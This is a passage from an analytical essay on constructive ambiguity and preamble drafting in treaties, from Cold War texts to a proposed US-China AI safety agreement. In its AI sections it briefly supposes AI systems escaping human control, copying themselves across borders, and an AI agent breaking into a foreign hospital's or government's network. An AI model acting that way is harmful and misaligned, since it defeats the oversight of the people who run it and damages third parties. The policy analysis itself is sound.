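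The Chinese verb had changed to *chengren* (承认), which can mean "admit" but is also the ordinary diplomatic word for recognizing a government. The same Chinese communiqué uses it where the English text has the United States "recognize" the People's Republic as China's sole legal government. An English reader therefore sees a stronger verb for the government than for the claim to Taiwan, while a Chinese reader sees the same verb for both.

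The White House staff had not intended the Chinese text to use the stronger verb *chengren*. Oksenberg (1979), in *A translation problem in the Joint Communique*, a memorandum from a China specialist on the National Security Council staff, records that he and his colleagues worked only from the English in the last days before the announcement and never saw the Chinese. Leonard Woodcock, the head of the American mission in Beijing, had assured them that the translation posed no problems. "Acknowledges" was constructive ambiguity because both governments understood its purpose. *Chengren* was not, since the staff in Washington learned of it only afterwards. Choosing it comes close to deceit if the Chinese drafters wanted to gain an advantage, but if they thought it a fair translation, it was an accident that a bilingual reader could have caught in minutes.

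Critics of the American position rely on the Chinese text. *China, Taiwan and the US*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, argues that *chengren* unambiguously means "recognizes" and that Washington noticed its mistake too late to complain. The American answer is that Washington chose the English verb to leave the question open. Neither side has persuaded the other, and the Congressional Research Service's *China/Taiwan* still describes US policy as "somewhat ambiguous and subject to different interpretations". Both governments still cite the communiqués, which according to the Congressional Research Service are one element of policy for Washington and the basis of the whole relationship for Beijing.

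The disputed verb "acknowledges" has probably lasted so long partly because the United States can "acknowledge" a position without officials in either capital having to do anything day to day.

### A missing article: Resolution 242

The UN Security Council passed Resolution 242 in November 1967, after Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights in the Six-Day War. The English text calls for the "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". With "the" or "all" before "territories", Israel would have had to leave everything it had taken. Without either word, Israel and the United States could say that Israel had to leave some of the territory, and that negotiations would decide how much. The Arab states and the Soviet Union could say that Israel had to leave all of it, since the words also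 allow that reading and the preamble stresses that states may not acquire territory by war.

In French, the same clause reads *des territoires occupés*. *Des* is here a contraction of *de les*, "from the", so a French reader would naturally take it to mean all the territories in question. *De territoires occupés* would have been as open as the English. Supporters of full withdrawal cite the French text, while supporters of partial withdrawal answer that the Council negotiated the resolution in English.

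Pehar attributes the omission to the Council's attempt to reconcile the ban on acquiring territory by war with every state's right to live within secure and recognized boundaries. He also points out that the resolution is so short that it does not specify which party should take which step.

Historians cited by Pehar have blamed the ambiguity for opposite reasons. Some believe that it let Israel subtly deceive the United States, and others that it let the United States support a continued occupation. According to a former Egyptian foreign minister, by 1969 President Nasser was comparing negotiations under the resolution to a dark room with no exit, and he continued them only to keep up appearances and please Washington.

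Papić's general defence of unclear rules applies well to such wording. Governments that argue about what a rule means still accept that it applies to them, and they have to defend their reading with reasons that others can examine. Papić thinks it much more dangerous when a government stops arguing in legal terms, and cites the US recognition of Israeli sovereignty over the Golan Heights in 2019 as an example. A clear ruling does not always settle a dispute. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Hungary and Slovakia had both acted unlawfully in a quarrel over dams on the Danube, but both kept to their old positions.

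The resolution also had a more practical result. Egypt and Israel named it as the basis of the framework for peace they reached at Camp David in 1978, and Israel then returned all of Sinai. They could do this because they had settled the Egyptian part of the question in plain terms. Nobody has settled the West Bank part, and the two readings of the resolution still differ there as much as ever.

### A noun: "assurances" or "guarantees"

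When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited the world's third largest nuclear arsenal. Its parliament insisted on legally binding security guarantees before giving the weapons up. The United States would not offer anything like the guarantees it gives its allies, and Russia did not want it to. Soldatenko (2023), in *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28*, shows how Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Britain worked around this disagreement in December 1994 by signing equally authentic English, Ukrainian and Russian texts whose wording did not match.

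The English text of the Budapest Memorandum offers "security assurances", while the Ukrainian and Russian texts offer "guarantees". A common explanation is that Ukrainian and Russian speakers treat the two words as synonyms. Soldatenko doubts this, because both languages have a closer word for "assurances" that the drafters could have used. The Ukrainian text also "enters into force" on signature, a phrase that the International Court of Justice has counted as a sign of a binding agreement, whereas the English and Russian texts only become "applicable". Ukraine's parliament could treat the memorandum as a treaty, while the American government could treat it as a political promise. If Steven Pifer, one of the American negotiators, is right that Washington told the others it intended only political commitments, then at least the diplomats were not deceived.

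Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Andriy Yermak, then the head of the Ukrainian president's office, called the memorandum "ill-fated" and said there should be no more like it. Soldatenko replies that without the ambiguity there would have been no agreement, and that Ukraine benefited from it. One benefit was a duty to consult, which according to a former Ukrainian diplomat helped end a confrontation with Russia over Tuzla Island in 2003. Another was a public bargain, disarmament in return for security, which Ukraine has used since 2014 to win weapons and diplomatic support.

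The ambiguity can hardly have caused the invasion, because the promise that Russia broke was one of the clearest in the text. Russia had wanted to recognize Ukraine's borders only within the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose association that succeeded the Soviet Union. Ukraine refused, and the signatories promised unconditionally to respect its "existing borders". They left open how Washington and London would have to respond if someone broke that promise. American negotiators said orally that the United States would take a strong interest and respond, but there is no public record of what the response would be. The fairer criticism is that the word "guarantees" helped a worried parliament accept less than it had asked for.

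Ukraine's parliament had made the country's accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conditional on guarantees in an "international legal document". If the memorandum is not legally binding, Soldatenko argues, Ukraine's consent to the treaty may have been defective. In 2014 Ukraine registered the memorandum with the UN as a treaty, which supports its view that the memorandum is binding but does not prove it. Russia calls the memorandum a political declaration, and American officials avoid saying whether it is binding.

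### When is ambiguity worth its price?

A negotiator who can't get clear wording today has two options, to sign the ambiguous text or to keep talking. Let V be the value of the deal, p the chance that the ambiguity later causes a dispute, and C the cost of that dispute. Let q be the chance that further talks produce clear wording, and D the cost of the delay. Signing now is worth V − pC on average. Talking on is worth qV − D, if failed talks leave the parties with nothing and clear wording causes no disputes. Ambiguity is therefore the better choice when

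V − pC > qV − D.

Suppose, for illustration, that a deal is worth 100, the chance of a dispute is 30 per cent, more talks have an even chance of succeeding, and delay means a loss of 5. Continuing to talk is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45. If a dispute would mean a loss of 80, signing is worth 100 − 0.3 × 80 = 76, and the negotiator should sign. If the loss would be 250, signing is worth 100 − 0.3 × 250 = 25, and the negotiator should keep talking. The two options are worth the same when the loss from a dispute is about 183.

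Other things being equal, the choice therefore depends on how much harm a dispute would do. This is why premise 4 is about duties, not statements of principle.

Negotiators will not know p or C, and they have a motive to underestimate both. According to Troitskiy, ambiguous deals appeal to parties because each is confident that events will bear out its own reading. A cautious government may also settle for a smaller but likelier gain while a bolder one holds out for a larger, less likely one, which makes more deals acceptable to both. But confidence can also lead the parties to accept a bad deal. Suppose that in the second example each side puts the chance of a dispute at 10 per cent when it is really 30 per cent. Each then values the ambiguous text at 75 and signs, although the text is worth only 25.

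### The case against: Oslo

The standard example of ambiguity gone wrong is the Oslo process between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which began with a Declaration of Principles in 1993. Brookings' *When Ambiguity is Destructive*, a commentary from early 2014, calls constructive ambiguity the hallmark of the Oslo agreements. It blames the technique for endless delays, the renegotiation of signed provisions, and the failure to carry out others, all of which reduced trust. It contrasts Oslo with the Egyptian-Israeli framework of 1978, which specified the final outcome, a full Israeli withdrawal from Sinai in exchange for security provisions.

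Pehar also cites critics who were concerned about the imbalance of power. Herbert Kelman, a psychologist who studied the conflict, wrote that the deliberate ambiguities favoured the stronger party because it was better placed to resolve them its own way. The Palestinian-American critic Edward Said went further and described the agreements as an Israeli deception. Marwan Bishara, a Palestinian writer, thought the ambiguity had led Palestinians to accept whatever was offered because they believed they could claim all their rights in the final negotiations.

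Pehar responds to the charge about power by arguing that ambiguity does not always help the stronger side, and that the parties do not have to treat it as a trial of strength. He thinks different readings of a clause usually reflect different beliefs about justice, stability or self-determination, and that the clause should start an argument about those beliefs, which he expects to be slow. This advice is attractive, but it assumes that little changes while the parties talk. Israeli settlements in the West Bank grew throughout the Oslo years, which changed what was left to negotiate.

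Some of the blame also belongs to postponement. The declaration openly left Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders to later negotiations. These were gaps in the sense used here, because the parties knew they had not settled them. Bishara's complaint about waiting for the final talks is largely about postponement.

Defenders of ambiguity can also question the comparison with 1978. Egypt and Israel could write down a clear final outcome because they had agreed on one, while the Israelis and Palestinians had not done so in 1993. Negotiators turn to ambiguity when a dispute is hard, and agreements on hard disputes fail more often whatever their wording. So the failure of many ambiguous agreements would not by itself show that ambiguity caused the failures.

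### A test of loose wording

To get around this problem, a researcher needs an agreement in which the difficulty of a provision was unrelated to how firmly the drafters worded it. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, think they have found one in the Paris Principles, a set of UN standards for national human rights institutions. These institutions are public bodies, such as human rights commissions, that monitor a government's conduct.

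Fifty people from 35 countries, few of them representing governments, met in Paris for three days in 1991. A working group of four wrote the text behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted it on the last day without debate. Two years later the UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged. Governments had almost no chance to weaken the parts they disliked. Much of the wording seems to result from the drafters' ignorance. They knew little about Latin American ombudsmen, for example, so they tended to word the features of those offices weakly or leave them out.

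Linos and Pegram listed 22 safeguards that such an institution might have and checked which existed in 107 countries. The Principles recommend eight in firm language, mostly with "shall", and nine in flexible language, mostly with "may", and leave out the other five. For example, an institution "shall" have as broad a mandate as possible but "may" be authorized to hear complaints, as the two explain in an article for Good Authority. Institutions older than the Principles had 63 per cent of the safeguards that the Principles later put in firm language and 64 per cent of those put in flexible language, so the firm group does not seem to have been easier to adopt.

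Among countries that set up institutions after the Paris meeting, the probability of adopting a safeguard was 0.55 if the Principles omitted it and 0.74 if they recommended it firmly. Safeguards recommended in flexible wording were no more likely to be adopted than those omitted. Firm wording raised the probability from 0.60 to 0.73 in democracies and from 0.42 to 0.81 in authoritarian states.

A second comparison, between institutions created before and after the meeting, is more troubling, because in authoritarian states the probability that an institution had a flexibly worded safeguard fell from 0.64 to 0.44. Linos and Pegram suspect that these governments did what the firm clauses required and cut back on the rest, but they call this finding tentative, since it compares different countries and includes only 30 authoritarian ones. Governments can also use a weak clause to justify leaving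 a power out. When critics in Chile, a democracy that had recently been a dictatorship, asked why its new institution could not hear individual complaints, a minister answered that under the Paris Principles this power was not indispensable.

The study's "flexible" language covers vague wording, options and caveats, and most of the weak clauses were optional. Hardly any were like "acknowledges", which had two definite readings, one wanted by each rival. The results are therefore relevant to constructive ambiguity only by analogy, though the same mechanism applies. A government that wants to do less can point to the weaker reading, and its critics cannot show that it has broken its word. Linos and Pegram argue that firm wording should matter at least as much in fields such as arms control, where each side can make its own compliance depend on the other's. They are less sure that the result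 for flexible wording would hold in an agreement that governments negotiated themselves.

The study suggests that an ambiguous deal may deliver less than the full V in the decision rule. If loose wording secured only 60 of the 100 in the first example, signing would be worth 60 − 24 = 36, and the negotiator should keep talking after all.

Defenders of flexible wording say that it brings in more countries. Linos and Pegram find tentative evidence for this, suggesting that China, Iran and Pakistan might have created human rights institutions sooner if the firm recommendations had been looser. Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that efforts to minimize legal ambiguity can make law harder to apply to new technologies, which matters for any text on AI. But Canfil's theory distinguishes two kinds of flexible wording, and the "divergent" kind leads to disputes. Constructive ambiguity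 looks divergent almost by definition, since drafters choose the words because the parties read them differently. A broad term that both sides would extend to new cases in the same way would not be divergent.

### Deals that closed on ambiguous terms

In *When is ‘Enough’ Enough?*, a PONARS Eurasia memo from about 2017, Troitskiy makes the case for ambiguity using agreements between Russia and Western governments. He defines ambiguity broadly, as a lack of clarity about the meaning of an important part of a deal, in substance or procedure. He argues that the parties sign because each expects to do well, and that usually neither gets what it expected. They tend to accept the result anyway, because it doesn't look like the rival's plan and reopening the conflict would be too damaging. Later events have weakened some of his examples.

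The first example is the 1990 understanding between Mikhail Gorbachev and Helmut Kohl, the Soviet and West German leaders, under which Soviet troops left East Germany in return for large loans. Troitskiy describes it as ambiguous on whether a united Germany would belong to NATO. This is doubtful, since Gorbachev publicly accepted German membership that July. The lasting dispute has been over what, if anything, Western leaders promised about countries further east. The troops did leave, however, and Germany united peacefully.

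Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, limits on uranium enrichment would expire after 15 years. Iran expected to be free to expand enrichment by then, while the other powers hoped it would no longer want to. The wording on expiry was fairly clear, so the parties were relying on different expectations about the future more than on an ambiguous clause. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, partly because he disliked the expiry dates.

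The Minsk II agreement of February 2015 is a purer case. It left open whether Ukraine would grant political reforms to the breakaway part of the Donbas before or after regaining control there. Moscow expected the reforms to legitimize the separatist leaders, while Kyiv expected to recover the border and then the territory. Fighting fell significantly, as Troitskiy points out, but the parties never settled the order, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. An article in Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, now cites the Minsk talks as proof of Western bad faith. The accusation serves Russia's case for the war, but ambiguous texts invite such accusations because each side remembers agreeing to its own reading and thinks the other side's reading is a trick.

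New START, the US-Russian treaty of 2010 on long-range nuclear weapons, lasted better. The two governments disagreed about whether it restrained American missile defences. Russia relied on language in the preamble that linked offensive and defensive weapons, while the US Senate refused to recognize any such restriction when it approved the treaty. Troitskiy doubts that the two governments could have concluded the treaty if they had insisted on settling this. But they set the limits on warheads and launchers in numbers that inspectors could check, not in wording open to two readings. The dispute about missile defence did not stop either side from carrying out the reductions in the twelve years before Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over the war in Ukraine.

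## Preambles that rest on shared interests

Russia could base its argument about missile defences on the preamble of New START because Article 31 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty's preamble part of the context for interpreting its obligations. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. This matters little here because the convention's rules on interpretation also count as customary law, which binds states outside the convention. Aceris Law, an arbitration firm, notes that some of those states have expressly accepted that parts of the convention reflect custom.

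### How an opening paragraph changes a duty

Suppose two governments sign a treaty under which each "shall notify the other of any serious AI incident", and they do not define "serious". A faulty AI filter then blocks every news site in one of the countries for two days. Whether the government has to report this may depend on the preamble:

- If the parties were "determined to protect democracy and human rights", a lawyer can argue that silencing the press is plainly serious.
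- If they reaffirmed "each state's sovereign right to govern its own networks", the failure looks like an internal matter.
- If they recognized that "AI failures can cause damage across borders", the government probably owes no report, though it would if an AI agent had broken into a foreign hospital's computers.

A preamble can help an interpreter choose only among meanings that the wording of an obligation allows. It can't raise a limit of 100 missile launchers to 120. But the parties can give a preamble more effect by referring to it in an operative clause. Article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention, reproduced in the State Department's *Convention on the Prohibition of Bacteriological (Biological) and Toxin Weapons*, required a conference after five years to check that "the purposes of the preamble" were being realized, along with the convention's provisions. The review would therefore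 cover even preamble phrases that a negotiator had accepted as harmless decoration.

### Missile defence: a common danger

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* in Moscow in May 1972, three months after the Shanghai Communiqué. It restricted each country's defences against long-range missiles to two areas, with at most 100 launchers in each. The preamble starts from the premise that nuclear war "would have devastating consequences for all mankind". It then claims that limits on missile defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and make nuclear war less likely. The reasoning was that a government expecting to lose some of its missiles to the other side's defences would build more.

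In the remaining paragraphs, the two countries recall their existing duty to negotiate on disarmament and express hopes for further limits and less tension. None of them mentions how either country governs itself. When the State Department (1972) sent the treaty to Nixon for submission to the Senate, it described the six paragraphs as "common premises and objectives". Both governments were willing to assert all of it jointly, so they did not need separate statements like those in the Shanghai Communiqué.

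A 1974 protocol, which cut the permitted areas from two to one, did bring in political principles by citation. Its preamble starts from the Basic Principles of Relations, which Nixon and Brezhnev had signed three days after the treaty. That document contains the Soviet term "peaceful coexistence" and a commitment to non-interference in internal affairs. The citation seems to have done little harm, since the protocol's duties concerned the number and location of sites, which left little room for the principles to affect how they were interpreted. In a less precise text, drafters would have to check what every document they cite contains.

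Agreement on the causal claim did not last. From 1983 President Reagan promoted a large missile defence programme because he believed it would make the United States safer, and in 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew the country from the treaty. Article XV allowed this on six months' notice if a party decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests". Governments that justify an agreement by their interests can later conclude that those interests have changed. Even so, the treaty remained in force for thirty years, including after the Soviet Union dissolved.

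### Biological weapons: a moral appeal that both blocs accepted

The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to classify as resting on either interests or values. Governments from both Cold War blocs signed it, and its preamble uses moral language. The parties declared themselves determined to exclude the use of these weapons "for the sake of all mankind" and convinced that such use would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind".

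The blocs had argued instead about whether the treaty should also ban chemical weapons. A British draft of July 1969 covered only biological weapons. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted to ban both in one treaty, while the United States thought that many states would not give up their chemical arsenals without reliable assurance that others had done so. In March 1971 the Soviet side accepted a treaty on biological weapons alone, and that August the two superpowers submitted separate but identical drafts. The preamble of the finished convention softened the Soviet concession by calling the ban a "first possible step" towards one on chemical weapons. The UN General Assembly commended the text by 110 votes to none. China stayed out and called the convention a "sham", but it objected to the missing ban on chemical weapons, not to the appeal to conscience. It joined in 1984, and UNODA's *Biological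 Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, now lists 189 parties.

The blocs could share the phrase because they would have applied it to the same cases. An American and a Soviet diplomat might have disagreed about where conscience comes from, but not about whether spreading anthrax over a city offends it. By contrast, both blocs praised democracy, and East Germany called itself the German Democratic Republic, but they disagreed about which governments were democratic. Drafters should therefore ask whether the parties would apply a word in the same way to the events that the agreement covers. A moral phrase can pass this test, while even a statement about interests can fail it, as the one about missile defences eventually did.

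Agreement on the moral phrase had little effect on conduct. The Soviet Union went on to run a vast secret biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The convention provided for no routine inspections, and a state that suspected a breach could complain only to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The moral appeal also required little of Washington, since Nixon had already renounced biological weapons unilaterally in November 1969.

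### The European AI convention: shared values as a condition

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It aims to make activities involving AI systems "fully consistent" with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the three values named in its full title. The preamble, in the English text published in March 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024), recognizes the value of extending cooperation to "other States sharing the same values". Further recitals, which the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch reproduces, describe both the dangers and the benefits of AI in terms of these three values.

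This drafting suits the convention's purpose. The Council of Europe is an organization of European states committed to those values, and the convention's duties are about protecting them, so the preamble helps interpreters read those duties as intended. The United States signed the convention in September 2024. But the Chinese government could hardly join without either claiming to share the understanding of democracy behind the convention or accepting that its own practice falls short. Using the same opening in an agreement for Washington and Beijing to warn each other about runaway software would exclude one of the two governments that matter most.

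### What each side fears

An interest-based preamble for the United States and China has to name a danger that both governments recognize, so it relies on premise 1. The American evidence is mostly remarks by Treasury Secretary Bessent. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes what he said after the Beijing summit in May, and *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports his speech of 10 November. For the Chinese evidence, Xiao describes President Xi's July speech at a conference in Shanghai and the statement issued by the conference's chair.

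| Danger | American officials | Chinese officials |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state groups | Bessent wants to make sure that they don't get hold of powerful models. | Xi calls for preventing malicious use; the chair's statement names terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals. |
| Loss of human control | Bessent wants human judgment "firmly in command". | Xi wants AI always under human control. |
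| An accident that looks like an attack | Bessent wants to prevent a "misunderstanding between our two systems". | Xi agreed in September to an alert channel. |
| Losing ground to the other country | Trump is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. | The commerce ministry has accused Washington of "AI hegemonism". |

The two sides' concerns match most clearly on misuse. Chinese fear of accidents is easier to find among scholars than in official speeches. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, warn that governments may increasingly see system failures as hostile intent. Bessent's wording was also ambiguous, since "our two systems" could mean two governments or two sets of machines.

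The two sides describe human control in almost the same words but may mean different things by them. In China the internet regulator also polices what models tell the public, so an official there might regard a chatbot that criticizes the Communist Party as out of control, while an American official would not. The danger they share, an AI system acting against its operators when they can't readily stop it, is narrower than the wording.

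Domestic policy is better evidence of what governments fear than speeches are, because politicians lose nothing by deploring terrorism in a speech. The American order of June 2026 set up classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the Chinese safety framework covers biological misuse and loss of control. Each government acted in its own interest. MacCarthy and Schonander make a similar point about the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In their reading, each side had its own reasons for the policy, and the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

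There is also an argument that these interests overlap whatever officials say. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than humans. Such a system could copy itself across borders, and an engineered disease would also spread across them. The same would be true of two democracies or two one-party states. The Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao suggests that the United States and China think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors.

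### The objection from rivalry

A government can want to avoid a catastrophe but want something else more. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a warning by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. On this view, the two governments share a fear but will not give up much to reduce the danger, because each also wants the lead.

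How much risk an American official would accept to stay ahead depends on how bad they think a world dominated by China would be, and that judgment depends largely on their view of China's governance model. In a 2024 essay urging the United States to compete fiercely for superintelligence, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the survival of the free world was at stake. Premise 1 still holds, because it asserts only that the interest exists, but how much a government will give up to act on that interest may depend heavily on ideology.

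Beijing worries that a safety agreement would be a trap. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incidents and testing methods, but she says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina). The suspicion has some basis. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has written that talks should aim at agreements likely to constrain China's development of AI, along with "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against using the talks to press China on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, because Beijing would see this as a covert way to hold back its industry. Bessent, who publicly leads the American side, floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies over the summer,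 according to Xiao.

### Is it a race that neither can leave?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) models this dispute as a simple game in which each country either races towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) or holds back. AGI means AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task. The numbers show how good each outcome is for a country, first as supporters of racing see it and then after the paper's corrections.

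| | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 5 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |

The upper row is a prisoner's dilemma. A country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 2 when they could have had 3. In the lower row, a country does best by matching its rival, whether the rival races or holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

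Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. In the lower row, holding back is then worth 5p on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Holding back is better when

5p > 1 + 2p, that is, when p > 1/3.

In the upper row, holding back is worth 3p and racing is worth 2 + 2p. Racing is worth more for every possible p, so no amount of trust would make holding back the better choice.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race because it would leave less time for safety work and raise the risk of war. They lower the value of racing alone because a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project before the leader gained a decisive advantage. They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would reduce the dangers further. A supporter of racing will object to the last change, since it assumes that cooperation works. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum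 ask readers to rely on the order of the numbers and not their size, so the threshold of one third is only an illustration.

Whether the two countries are racing at all is also in dispute. Rendall and colleagues find that China's public statements and behaviour do not obviously suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and that secrecy and technology controls fall short of those in the nuclear arms race. They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, which doesn't look like consistent racing either. This evidence is about public behaviour, so it would not reveal a secret programme. They also warn that talk of a race could persuade Beijing to start one, which in the game means a lower p.

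### What warnings and shared testing practice would cost

The two governments do not have to settle the race to agree on warnings. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese network. If Washington keeps quiet, there is a chance p that Beijing takes the intrusion for an attack and retaliates. If Washington explains, there is a smaller chance r that Beijing retaliates anyway because it does not believe the explanation. Let L be the damage from retaliation and c the cost of admitting the accident. Washington gains by warning when

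(p − r)L > c.

With invented values of 10 per cent for p, 4 per cent for r, 1,000 for L and 20 for c, the warning reduces the expected loss by 60, which is more than the 20 Washington loses by sending it. Washington should therefore send it even if Beijing would never do the same in return, and even if the two are racing. Rivalry mainly affects c, since a report of the accident may reveal how capable the agent is, and r, since a distrustful government may suspect that the "accident" was an attack that went wrong.

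But if a laboratory contains an accident before anyone outside notices, Beijing cannot misread it, so p is close to zero and Washington has no selfish reason to report it. Washington would do so only in exchange for similar reports from China. An agreement that relied on self-interest alone would therefore leave out these near misses, which may be among the most useful incidents to learn from.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, support the view that rivals can cooperate in some areas without losing much advantage. They compared four kinds of joint work by asking whether each could advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create an opening for sabotage. Shared protocols looked suitable, including standards for AI incidents that set a common definition and rules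 on what to report to whom. Drafting them mostly means writing down what both sides already know. The main danger is that a government will use the standards to favour its own companies. Research on ways to verify claims about AI systems also looked suitable, although inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security.

Bucknall and colleagues were more cautious about evaluations. To find out how dangerous a model is, testers use elicitation techniques, which draw out its best performance. For example, telling a model to think step by step used to improve its results on many tasks. A tester who shares such a technique may therefore help a rival make its models more capable. A precise test of hacking ability also gives developers a target to aim for.

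Bessent expects the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". They could share some of this at little risk, such as when a developer tests a model, who reviews the results and which findings delay a release. Sharing methods for drawing out a model's full ability to attack computer networks would be riskier. MacCarthy and Schonander include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, among the subjects for exchange. Those exchanges would probably need to limit detail about cyber and biological weapons.

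One proposal for easing the fear of a trap is that each government describe its own practice and adopt whatever it finds useful, without negotiating or making its conduct depend on the other's. The talks would exclude chips, access to American models and limits on open-source models. Such talks could hardly trap anyone, but they also wouldn't restrain a government determined to race.

Premise 1 therefore holds best for warnings about visible accidents and for keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and criminals. It gives less support to limits on AI development, because each government would be giving up something it believes the other might use against it. A joint preamble claiming a common interest in slowing AI development would go beyond what either government has accepted, and a government that believed it was ahead would have reason to refuse it.

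## Leaving values language out

An interest-based preamble gives the reasons for an agreement, but drafters still have to deal with the words that divide the parties. They can attribute those words to one side, as the Shanghai Communiqué did with "revolution", or leave them out. Premise 2 requires that at least one of these be possible for AI. There is now some evidence about leaving them out, from multilateral AI texts that governments negotiated between 2023 and 2026. Some of these texts mention human rights and some do not, and the United States and China joined most of them.

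### Three forms of omission

In a hypothetical agreement, two governments promise to notify each other of serious AI failures. They disagree about whether the state should control what AI models tell the public, and they don't want that dispute to delay the agreement.

An agreement uses *plain silence* when no clause refers to the dispute. The text deals with notification and never mentions censorship, free expression or public order. Similarly, the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not mention communism or capitalism. Silence is easy to negotiate because the two sides don't have to agree on how to describe their disagreement, but either side can later argue about what the silence meant.

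A *without-prejudice clause* names the dispute and rules out some of those arguments. It might read, "Nothing in this agreement affects either side's position on state control of AI content." To write one, the negotiators have to agree on what to call the dispute. One side might call it "censorship" and the other "content security", so even this modest clause can take some bargaining.

*System-neutral wording* covers the disputed subject in terms that each side defines under its own law. A clause might read, "Each side shall notify the other through its competent authorities and in accordance with its applicable laws." The American warning might then come from a testing body that works with companies by consent, and the Chinese one from a regulator that also polices speech. Both governments accept that the clause will work differently in each country, whereas in constructive ambiguity the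 parties hold incompatible readings of the same clause.

Of the three, only system-neutral wording can itself create a duty concerning the disputed subject. Silence and without-prejudice clauses keep the dispute from affecting duties elsewhere in the text.

### How the Antarctic Treaty set sovereignty aside

The best-known without-prejudice clause is Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in December 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognized none, but both reserved the right to make claims later.

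Silence would not have been enough. Under international law a state can strengthen a claim to territory by acting as its owner, and weaken it by letting others do so without protest. A claimant that admitted foreign scientists or inspectors under a treaty silent on sovereignty would have worried that it was giving its land away. Article IV removes that worry in five steps:

1. No party gives up a claim it has already made. Chile's claim is as good, or as bad, after signing as before.
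2. No party gives up its grounds for a claim it has not yet made. This protected the United States and the Soviet Union.
3. No party changes its position on whether to recognize anyone else's claim.
4. Nothing that anyone does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support a claim, weaken one or create a new right of sovereignty.
5. No party may make a new claim, or enlarge an old one, while the treaty is in force.

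The Soviet Union had opened its Mirny station in 1956 on a coast that Australia claims. Under the fourth step, the Soviet Union could run the station for decades, and Australia could leave it alone, without either country gaining or losing any right to the land. The treaty also lets each of the original parties send observers to any station at any time. When Australians inspected a Soviet base, they were not exercising authority over Australian soil, and the Soviet staff who let them in were not acknowledging that it was Australian.

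Setting sovereignty aside left a practical gap, because sovereignty normally determines whose police and courts have authority in a place. The drafters filled part of it by making observers and exchange scientists answerable only to their own countries. For disputes about anyone else, the treaty requires the governments concerned to consult each other. Drafters of an AI agreement will face a similar task if they leave out how each state governs AI, because the agreement will still have to specify whom to contact in each state.

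A simple "nothing in this agreement affects" clause achieves only what the first three steps do. It protects the parties' positions from arguments based on the text, but not from arguments based on years of conduct under it. If American officials warned China's internet regulator about AI failures for ten years, someone might argue that Washington had come to accept the regulator's role in controlling speech. A clause modelled on the fourth step would provide that no warning, reply or visit counts for or against either side's position.

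The comparison with the Antarctic Treaty has limits. A legal clause can freeze territorial claims because they are legal claims, but it can't freeze an argument about democracy. A ban on "new claims" would mean asking politicians to stop praising their own system. Antarctica was also remote, and nobody was making much money there in 1959. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of each other's Antarctic bases while aiming nuclear weapons at each other, and the treaty remains in force.

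### Six AI texts and who joined them

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain hosted the first of a series of international AI summits. The declaration of the AI Safety Summit (2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and China but not Russia, and the European Union. New Zealand joined a year later.

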